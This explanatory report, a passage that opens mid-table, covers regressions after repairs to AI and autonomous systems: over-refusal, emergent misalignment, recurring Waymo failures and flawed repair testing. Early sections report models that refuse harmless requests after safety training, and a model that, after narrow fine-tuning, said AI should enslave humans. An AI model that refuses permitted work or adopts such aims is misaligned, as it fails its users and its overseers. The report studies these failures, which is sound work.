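| Random jailbreaks and as many look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training only on the hardest jailbreaks stopped 9.4 more attacks per 100, but it also added 61.4 wrong refusals per 100 harmless look-alikes. If attacks and look-alikes were equally common, that would be about 6.5 wrong refusals for each additional attack stopped. If look-alikes were 100 times as common, there would be about 650. Judging whether the repair was worthwhile therefore requires an estimate of how often users send each kind of prompt.

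*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. A harmful request also contains harmless wording, such as "explain the steps" or "filing cabinet", and training links all of it to refusal. The researchers removed the harmful part from each training request and tested a model on what remained. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. It refused all of them after training with all the weight on harmful examples, and 71% after training with a fifth of the weight on harmful examples.

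Repairs for sycophancy carry a similar risk. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between a model changing its answer because the user pushes back without offering anything new and changing it because the user supplies relevant evidence. A repair should reduce the first kind of change without making the model ignore evidence.

### Broad change from narrow training

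Training on a narrow task can change a model's conduct more widely, as well as weaken its skills or judgement. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the apparent purpose of the code evidently mattered too.

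Later work supports the effect, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found that susceptibility varied widely. It was negligible in Qwen3.8-27B, though the training method may have had less effect on that model. All eight also gave fewer coherent answers after the training, and an incoherent answer can score badly without showing any change in the model's aims. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might use this to decide where to look for side effects.

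Reversing the change may be harder than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that differences in the length of the training replies largely explained this. With length held constant, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The paper concludes that earlier demonstrations may have overstated how robust the effect is.

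Developers normally repair failures by training on good behaviour, so these experiments differ from an ordinary repair. They are more relevant when labels are wrong or a reward favours bad behaviour, because a small batch of faulty examples could then affect answers on unrelated subjects.

### Countermeasures and what they give up

The simplest protection is replay, mixing old training data with the new. It takes more computing, and the old data has to be relevant. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general harmless instructions with 248 harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests. After safety training with the general set, one model refused 96% of school maths problems, compared with 1% with the matched set. But with the matched set, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 8.0% of the time instead of 1.4%. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety when they mixed in harmless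 examples that resembled harmful ones.

Another method penalises the new model for departing from the old one. An ordinary penalty also preserves the old model's mistakes, including the one under repair, so Yan and colleagues made theirs stronger on training cases that the old model got right. When they retrained a classifier of the same design on the same data, the penalty reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate barely changed (30.29% without the penalty, 30.47% with it). Because this test gave the new model nothing new to learn, the result doesn't show how much the penalty would hinder a real repair.

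Developers can also interpolate between the two models, setting each weight to

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_old + λ × θ_new

With λ = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. Averaging the weights needs no further training, and developers can choose λ using a held-out test. However, they may lose part of the repair. The two models must also have the same structure, and a halfway model won't necessarily perform halfway between them. Li and colleagues tested a related method that averages several retrained versions of one model. The averaged model was more accurate than an ordinary model and less affected by watermarks, but more affected by backgrounds. It was also trained on a much larger set of pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

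Putting a repair in a separate component leaves the model's original weights unchanged. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds a veto that can replace a model's answer only with a refusal to answer. The researchers set its threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would block. Because the veto can only withhold answers, it can't introduce new wrong answers or teach the model right ones.

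Retraining only a network's last layer is less restrictive, but its success depends on what the earlier layers have learned. On Alavi's bird pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In another test, a network trained from scratch had never learned to recognise the animals properly. Retraining its last layer alone reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining.

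A developer can also keep the old model and send it the cases that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases. In the best of three examples, it recovered 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it recovered 27% but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had right. Sheng and Lu chose the signal for selecting these cases after seeing the results, so a developer would probably do somewhat worse.

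Regression tests can stop a damaged model from being released, though they don't prevent the damage. If they contain only past failures, they will miss new errors in situations the model has always handled correctly, so developers should include ordinary successes as well. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) shows how to do this for a corrected fact. It retests connected facts that the model previously had right, along with 50 unrelated questions to detect a general decline. Requiring zero new errors would block almost every update, since even equally accurate models get different cases wrong. Developers therefore have to decide which new errors are serious enough to stop a release.

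### Repairs that improve both

A repair that only moves a threshold, as in the braking example, unavoidably trades missed dangers against false alarms. Training that makes a model better at distinguishing dangerous cases from harmless ones can reduce both.

Alavi's bird classifier improved in this way once the repair covered both misleading cues. Accuracy was then at least 98.2% in every group, including the pictures on which it had fallen when the repair covered only one cue. On the car pictures, a method that proposed edits based on the model's mistakes raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% and closed all three gaps when it chose from exact edits supplied with the benchmark. With edits made by an image generator, which often failed to change the background, worst-group accuracy reached 72.0%.

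Yu and colleagues retrained a robot arm on diagnosed failures, and it improved in the original conditions as well as in those that had caused the failures. The original policy had plenty of room to improve in both settings, and the training set included the policy's original real data, which is a form of replay.

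## Two Waymo driving failures that recurred after software repairs

Two well-documented failures in Waymo's robotaxis recurred after the company had repaired them. In one, cars drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. In the other, they drove into closed freeway lanes. Much of the evidence comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. The reports describe the defect, the sequence of events and the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, so the recalls didn't send any cars back to a garage.

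Waymo describes software changes in these filings but does not say how much of the work was retraining. Some of it may have been new program rules or settings. The two cases are therefore evidence about post-incident repairs in general, and can't show that retraining in particular fell short.

### How a new prediction method led cars past school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus) and stay stopped until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then set off again too early. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

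Waymo's software already had a feature that moved a car when it calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle, including a public bus or school bus. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then sent it past the bus's flashing lights.

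The August release thus produced negative flips on public roads. Testing the prediction method and the older feature separately could have missed the fault, because it appeared only when the two worked together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches much of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
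| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after news reports of an incident in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 1 December | Austin's school district records another violation |
| Early December | Waymo collects data with seven of the district's buses |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more Austin buses |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board opens an investigation |
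| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the repair worked |

The repair made the car prioritize staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo does not say that it also corrected the mistaken prediction. If it didn't, cars may still misjudge what a stopped bus is about to do, and the new priority only prevents that mistake from causing this particular violation. The same update included other improvements around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not show which change had worked.

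### Violations during and after the rollout

Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but it learned of the violations only when the Atlanta incident led it to review its footage. Its bus drivers had not reported any, the district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of classes, and 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025).

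Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in the recall. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's violations are unaccounted for. Some of those may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause. Waymo also wrote that its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which suggests some cars passed buses before the August release too.

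The Atlanta incident probably had a different cause. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, giving those signals higher priority would not have helped, because the car could not detect them.

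On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD about its software updates. Two weeks later the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school.

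Those five violations are weak evidence against the repair. All five happened by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the repair until 17 November, so the cars may still have had the old software. The violations do show that a company shouldn't tell people a fault is fixed when it has only begun to install the fix.

The violation on 1 December is stronger evidence, because by then every affected car had the update. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* reports that a district official said the violation showed the changes had not resolved the problem. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) describes a December video in which a car drove through the stop and halted only afterwards. With the fault described in the recall, the car would have slowed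 or stopped first and then moved off, so the video points to another cause, perhaps a failure to recognise the signals in time.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo nevertheless said on 5 December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, and that it declined to suspend service near schools. In the recall it filed five days later, Waymo formally reported the software it had finished installing in November and added no new repair.

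### Collecting data with the district's buses

In early December the district also offered Waymo the use of buses and a parking lot for testing. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo said it was collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Light patterns matter mainly to a car that can't tell whether a bus's signals are on. The recall concerned cars that saw the signals and drove on anyway, so Waymo was evidently looking beyond that fault.

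The seven buses added variety, but a parking lot lacks much of what makes these encounters difficult, such as low sun, children crossing and oncoming traffic that hides the stop arm. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the session. Waymo may not have used the data to change the cars' software by then, so these violations don't show that the data was useless.

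The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January according to School Transportation News, or 23 according to Education Week (2026). Four or five of them came after the rollout, in perhaps six weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the autumn rate of about 1.5 a week, there would have been around nine. The repair may have helped, but with numbers this small the difference could also be due to chance, and the amount of driving Waymo did near buses may have changed.

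### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The January violations led to an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator that can recommend changes but not order them. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs one of the violations.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was driving east on a street with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. A westbound school bus had stopped for students with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise cars from a distance. A worker in Michigan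 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The vehicle behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The outcome was the same as in the autumn, but the immediate cause was a worker's mistake. Of the four distances for testing a repair, this is the furthest from the original failure. Waymo could have completely repaired the fault in the recall and still had this violation. Better recognition of bus signals might have made the question to the worker unnecessary. A more direct repair would be to require a second person's agreement before a car passes something that may be a school bus, or to give the worker a clearer view. Which repair is better depends on why the worker answered wrongly, which the NTSB did not explain in its preliminary report.

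An error like this could also put a wrong label in training data. If a developer used remote workers' answers as labels, this bus would be marked as one that a car may pass.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in March, and its investigation was still open in November. The second January case happened two days after the first and involved a bus on a special-needs route. The preliminary report does not describe what the car did, so the violation could have come from the fault behind the recall, an error like the remote worker's, or something else.

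### NHTSA's review of the school-bus repair

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the repair, but it has not concluded that the repair failed.

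Most incidents can come after the repair without the failure having become more frequent. Suppose that cars passed 10 buses a month for two months before the repair and three a month during eight school months after it. There would be 20 incidents before the repair and 24 after it, although the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. If Waymo's cars also drove more in the later period, the rate per encounter would have fallen further.

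NHTSA marked its total count as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which examines the NHTSA document, also quotes Waymo's reply that it had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is consistent with a successful later repair, but it may partly reflect fewer chances to record a violation, because many buses have no cameras and schools close for much of the summer.

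### Cars in closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures started in April 2026, and Waymo described them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This time the company restricted freeway driving before making each change, then lifted the restriction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
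| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs repaired software, and starts to resume freeway service on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight incidents |
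| 9 November | Three cars enter a closed section of a Bay Area freeway |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

The April changes, which included better awareness of freeway closures, may have helped cars avoid planned construction zones like those in Phoenix. The May failures were different because the cars drove between cones that marked the next lane as closed. Waymo attributed this to giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

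As in the fire-engine example, those explanations call for different repairs. One requires better detection and the other requires different priorities. The June software addressed both, and it also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo added better information about planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered one. Because Waymo combined several measures, as it did in the school-bus update, it will be harder to tell which one failed if cars enter closures again.

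*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall, 26E086, covers eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The three cars on 9 November entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's motor-vehicle department called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety", and its spokesman noted that they followed corrective actions taken after the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order was also partly a response to a Waymo car that tried to get around a police traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, so this car faced a different situation from a lane closed with cones.

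Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. It said the failures arose in "unusual circumstances" and caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That description doesn't show whether the autumn cars missed the closures, recognised them but gave priority to another hazard, or failed for a third reason, so although the outcome recurred, the underlying fault may have been different.

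The recalls also covered different vehicles. The June recall applied to 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and the November recall applied to 4,488 cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system. If some of the autumn failures involved sixth-generation cars, those failures could reflect a difference between the systems. Failures in fifth-generation cars that had the June software would be the strongest evidence that the repair was inadequate.

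The three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure, probably for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence about the repair than three cars entering unrelated closures would. An investigator would want to count both the cars, to measure how many times workers were put at risk, and the closures, which are better for judging how widely the repair works. The investigator would also want the number of closures that cars handled correctly.

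### Restricting operations before repairing the software

Waymo was more cautious with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating when and where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. It reported these limits in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

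These limits reduced the danger at once, but they didn't make the cars better at handling floods. Until the final remedy arrives, a car that meets floodwater outside the restricted times and places may still fail to stop, so the protection depends on accurate weather information and maps.

Waymo also restricted freeway driving, but it began lifting the second restriction nine days after it started installing the June repair. The autumn incidents suggest that the test for reopening freeways was too weak, although the filing doesn't describe that test. In the school bus case, Waymo rejected the district's request for a restriction. Pausing service during school travel hours would have protected children from the fault behind the recall, unseen signals and remote workers' mistakes. Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours.

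### Better than human drivers, or ten times worse?

Waymo defends its overall record by saying that its cars have one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that two of Waymo's school-bus fixes appear to have failed. He estimates, in what he calls a "back-of-the-envelope" analysis, that its cars commit school-bus violations at perhaps ten times the human rate.

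Both claims can be true. A car could be safer than human drivers overall and much worse at handling stopped buses, because these encounters are a small part of driving and most illegal passes don't cause an injury. However, Koopman may have counted one failed fix twice, since the November update and the December recall refer to the same software.

His argument is stronger when he questions what millions of earlier miles can prove about new software. He argues that if the bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles did not show how the changed software would behave around buses. Waymo's explanation of the recall supports this, since it says the fault appeared only with the August release. A long safety record is still evidence about the parts of the system that stay the same, but developers have to check how each new version behaves in rare situations.

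Austin's figures show what data would be needed to test Koopman's estimate. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. If half of those, 3,500, had occurred by mid-January, and Waymo cars accounted for 24, Waymo's share of violations would be about 0.7%. Whether that is good or bad depends on Waymo's share of encounters with stopped buses.

| Waymo's share of encounters | Its violation rate compared with other drivers |
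|---|---|
| 0.07% | About 10 times as high |
| 0.2% | About 3.4 times as high |
| 0.7% | About the same |
| 2% | About one third as high |

Koopman's estimate would be right if Waymo cars accounted for about one in 1,400 encounters with school buses. If they accounted for one in 50, they would be doing much better than other drivers. Waymo's share of the city's traffic is a poor substitute for this figure, because its cars may drive at different times and in different neighbourhoods from school buses.

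A fair comparison would measure the share of vehicles that pass a school bus when the law requires them to stop. Stop-arm cameras capture vehicles that fail to stop, so researchers would need other footage to count the drivers who obeyed. The comparison would also need to use similar streets, because ordinary drivers evidently commit many violations in some places. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

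In its December 2025 request, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That count could help NHTSA compare Waymo with human drivers if it had a matching figure for them. It would not be enough to judge the repair, because NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident but only one total of encounters for each car. Comparing the old software with the new would require a separate total for each version, counting only buses with active signals. For freeways, the equivalent figure is the number of closures that cars with each version approached, including those they correctly stayed out of.

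## Testing a repair when the failures are also training data

Waymo had to judge from tests whether its school-bus and freeway repairs worked before releasing them. Developers who repair rare failures seldom have enough cases for such tests, because the recorded incidents are both the best training examples and the obvious test cases.

### Regression tests and held-out tests

Failures the system has trained on can still be used in a regression test, which checks only whether a known failure has come back. Including them in a held-out test makes its results unreliable, because that test is meant to estimate how often the system will fail on new cases.

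The same set of failures can't serve for long as both a guide to repairs and a held-out test. When a regression test fails, engineers study the case and change the system until it passes, and from then on the case is no longer held out. A release therefore needs one result on past failures and a separate result on new incidents that weren't used for repairs, because a self-driving car could pass tests on all 300 of its past failures and still fail on one in three new incidents.

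### Ten incidents and 200 clips

Developers can easily misjudge a repair when each incident yields many examples. Suppose a self-driving car has failed in 10 incidents, and engineers make 20 near-identical clips from each. They shuffle the 200 clips, train on 160 and test on the other 40. On average, each incident then has 16 clips in the training set and four in the test set. If the retrained car passes all 40 tests, that doesn't show it can handle a new incident, because it has trained on nearly identical clips.

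If a system fails a share *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect run 5% of the time is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With *n* = 40, this gives 7.2%, so the developer might claim 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 7.2% of such cases. But if the engineers had held out three whole incidents and trained on the other seven, and the car had passed all three, *n* would be 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate for new incidents would be 63%.

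| Independent incidents held out, all passed | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 7.2% figure is wrong for two reasons. The car trained on clips from the same incidents, so it may have memorised them. The 40 clips are also not independent, because clips from one incident share a street, weather and vehicles. A car that passes one will probably pass the others, so the extra passes add little evidence.

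A standard formula for grouped data shows how much the extra clips are worth. If each incident supplies *m* clips and ρ is the correlation between results within an incident, then *n* clips are worth roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. Three held-out incidents with 20 clips each make 60 clips. They are worth 60 cases if ρ is 0, about six if it is 0.5, and three if it is 1. Near-identical clips will be close to the last of these. A developer can avoid guessing ρ by counting incidents. The three Waymo cars that entered the same closure near Burlingame would count as one.

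A developer with only 10 incidents can use all of them as tests by training 10 times, leaving out a different incident each time. If every version passes the incident it didn't train on, the cap falls to about 26%. That figure is approximate because the training sets overlap, and it applies more to the repair method than to the version the developer releases.

### How repeated decisions fit a test

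A developer can overfit a test set without training on it. If engineers try a dozen versions and keep the one with the best held-out score, some of that version's score is due to luck on those cases. If they also use the scores to decide what to try next, this inflation can accumulate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this adaptive reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their examples include tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop training.

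If 100 models answer a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, each should score about 50%. A developer who reports only the best score will get about 54% by luck.

Now suppose the developer uses the scores to build one more model, which takes a vote among the 100 models after reversing the answers of every model that scored below 50%. Each vote is now slightly more likely to be right than wrong on this test, and these small advantages add up. The combined model will score about 60% on the test, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

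| Coin-tossing models tried | Best single score | Score of the combined model | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

When a developer chooses *k* questions about a test set of *n* cases in advance, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). When each question can depend on earlier answers, the error can grow as √(k/n). Going from 100 questions to 10,000 while keeping the error the same therefore requires about twice as many cases in the first situation and 100 times as many in the second.

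A team that keeps every change that raises the test score and drops every change that lowers it is doing something similar to combining models that guess at random, which no developer would do on purpose. This holds even if nobody on the team has looked at any of the test cases.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a way to reuse a test set by limiting what each use reveals. In their main method, Thresholdout, software stands between the developer and the held-out cases:

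1. The developer submits a measurement, such as a new version's accuracy.
2. The software calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two results are close, the software confirms only that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, which suggests overfitting, it returns a result blurred with random noise.

The number of questions the software can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of the number of cases.

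Thresholdout is less suited to testing a repair for a rare failure. Its guarantee assumes independent cases, so the sample size is again the number of incidents, and with a few dozen incidents the noise could hide a real difference between versions. A large network may also pass nearly all its training cases. Its training and held-out results would then often differ widely, and Thresholdout would repeatedly have to give answers based on the held-out data, which reveal more about that data.

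A second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is at least 95%. Ten such answers can form at most 2^10 = 1,024 sequences. If any one check, fixed in advance, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misleading the developer, the chance after ten answers is at most 1,024 in 100,000, or about 1%. A report listing which of 50 cases failed could take 2^50 forms, about a quadrillion, so the same calculation would guarantee nothing. A developer who wants to reuse a small test should therefore look only at whether a version passed, not at which cases failed.

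### Reuse and contamination in well-known benchmarks

In practice, reuse often does less damage than the worst case allows. Dwork and colleagues named ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as an example of a heavily reused test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, and they concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. If overfitting from years of reuse had caused the drop, the later gains should have shrunk on the new photographs. Instead, models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and by a wider margin.

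This is good evidence that a reused test can still rank models correctly even when its scores are too high, but it is weaker evidence about tests built from field failures. If k is the number of adaptive questions and n is the number of test examples, √(k/n) is about 0.14 for 1,000 questions on the usual ImageNet test of 50,000 photographs. It reaches 0.45 after just 10 questions on a test of 50 incidents. Repair teams also tend to study each failure in detail, which gives them far more information than a score.

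SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems described earlier, failed as a test for other reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because of its faulty grading and partly because models had seen some of the answers in training (contamination). An early sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes.

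OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, using up to 15 turns per problem to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also withdrew that recommendation after its audit found many broken tasks.

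Contamination can also affect tests made from field failures. If someone posts a successful jailbreak on a public forum, a language model may later train on the post, even if the developer kept that jailbreak out of the repair data. OpenAI advises protecting published test files with passwords and filtering training data for canary strings, which are distinctive text that marks a file as test material. It also favours problems that experts write privately.

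### An automated repair loop with a held-out gate

Software that repairs itself can make these decisions much faster than a team of engineers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built such a loop for AI agents. It changes the agent's harness, which is the set of instructions, tools and control rules around a language model, and leaves the model's weights alone. The loop divides the tasks into two fixed groups, held-in and held-out. In each round, it does the following:

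1. It runs the agent on the held-in tasks and groups the failures by cause.
2. The same model reads a summary of these failures and proposes several small edits to the harness.
3. The loop tests each edit on both groups of tasks, running every task twice.
4. It accepts an edit only if the number of passes rises in at least one group and falls in neither.

The model is never shown what happened on the held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried three models on three benchmarks, and all nine final harnesses did better on both the held-out tasks and the others. GLM-5 improved most, from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks in AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across several apps.

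The held-out tasks are used to decide which edits to keep, so their scores partly reflect selection. If results vary by chance from run to run, an edit that does nothing has a roughly even chance of matching or beating the old score in each of the two task groups, so about one useless edit in four would pass both. Each edit that passes by chance raises the recorded score without improving the agent.

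Luck on this scale can't plausibly explain GLM-5's gain of 36.7 points in AppWorld, but it could easily explain the model's gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 48.5% to 50.0% of held-out attempts, or one more success in 66. Contamination matters less here than in OpenAI's case, since Zhang and colleagues compare each model only with itself. A third group of tasks, used once after the last round, would give a cleaner estimate of how much the agents improved.

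How a developer divides the tasks also matters. SWE-bench Verified draws its problems from 12 code projects, and Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 of them in proportion to each project's size in the benchmark, so both groups probably include problems from the same projects. An edit that helps with one project's testing tools could raise the scores on both groups without helping on other projects, just as a repair can pass a test on new clips of an old incident without working on other incidents.

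### A procedure for releasing a repair

A developer can guard against most of these problems by settling the order of work before training starts.

1. **Split by incident, then by cause.** All clips, rewordings and simulated variants of an incident go on the same side of the split. Where there are enough incidents, the developer also holds out a whole group with the same cause and a different appearance, such as tow trucks when the training incidents all involve fire engines. Self-Harness has a useful rule for grouping: two failures belong together only if they match in what went wrong, in what the agent did, and in whether that behaviour caused the failure. Two timeouts with different causes would go into different groups.
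2. **Seal some of the tests.** Someone outside the repair team keeps them, logs every use and reports only whether the version passed.
3. **Write down the stopping rules.** These state what result blocks the release, what result during the rollout would bring back the old version, and how long each stage lasts. People who set a limit after seeing the results tend to find reasons why a bad result doesn't count.
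4. **Rerun the old cases.** They should include past failures and ordinary successes, for the reasons given earlier.
5. **Compare the old and new systems silently.** The new version runs in shadow mode on the same inputs as the old one, and reviewers judge the cases where the two differ. If the new version is better in five such cases and worse in three, the developer has learned very little, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that favourable 36% of the time. Using real traffic also makes it harder for a language model to recognise that it is being tested.
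6. **Release in stages.** The new version goes first to a small share of users or cars, ideally in places where a failure would do least harm.

A stage has to be long enough to reveal the failure being tested for. Suppose the old version of a car's software fails on average once in 100,000 miles and the new one fails twice. In a first stage of 100,000 miles, the new version has a 14% chance of not failing at all, and the old one has a 26% chance of failing at least twice. A first stage without failures can rule out a drastically worse version, but it can't show that a rare fault has gone.

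Checking results repeatedly during the rollout also makes false positives more likely. If a developer tests for a statistically significant difference after each of five equal stages, using the usual 5% standard each time, two identical versions will appear to differ about 14% of the time. In response, the developer can stop early for signs of harm but wait until the planned end to declare success.

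### What the FDA asks about retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can examine this process in advance for AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), revises a December 2024 text. According to the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), the revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy.

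The FDA's December 2024 text separates training data from tuning data, which manufacturers use to choose between versions, and from test data, which they use to measure the result. By this standard, the held-out tasks in Self-Harness are tuning data. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data. This is the medical equivalent of splitting by incident.

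The FDA also expects manufacturers to sequester test data, meaning they have no access to it while developing the device. It asks those that plan to reuse test data what will stop them from learning too much about the data and the results. The guidance prescribes no method, so a manufacturer could propose fresh data for each update, yes-or-no reports or something like Thresholdout.

Manufacturers should set acceptance criteria beforehand and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. Suppose a patient monitor detects 95% of emergencies, and the criteria allow a loss of up to one percentage point. If the manufacturer compares each update only with the previous version, five acceptable updates could lower detection to 90%. Comparing each update with the original as well would keep detection at 94% or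 higher.

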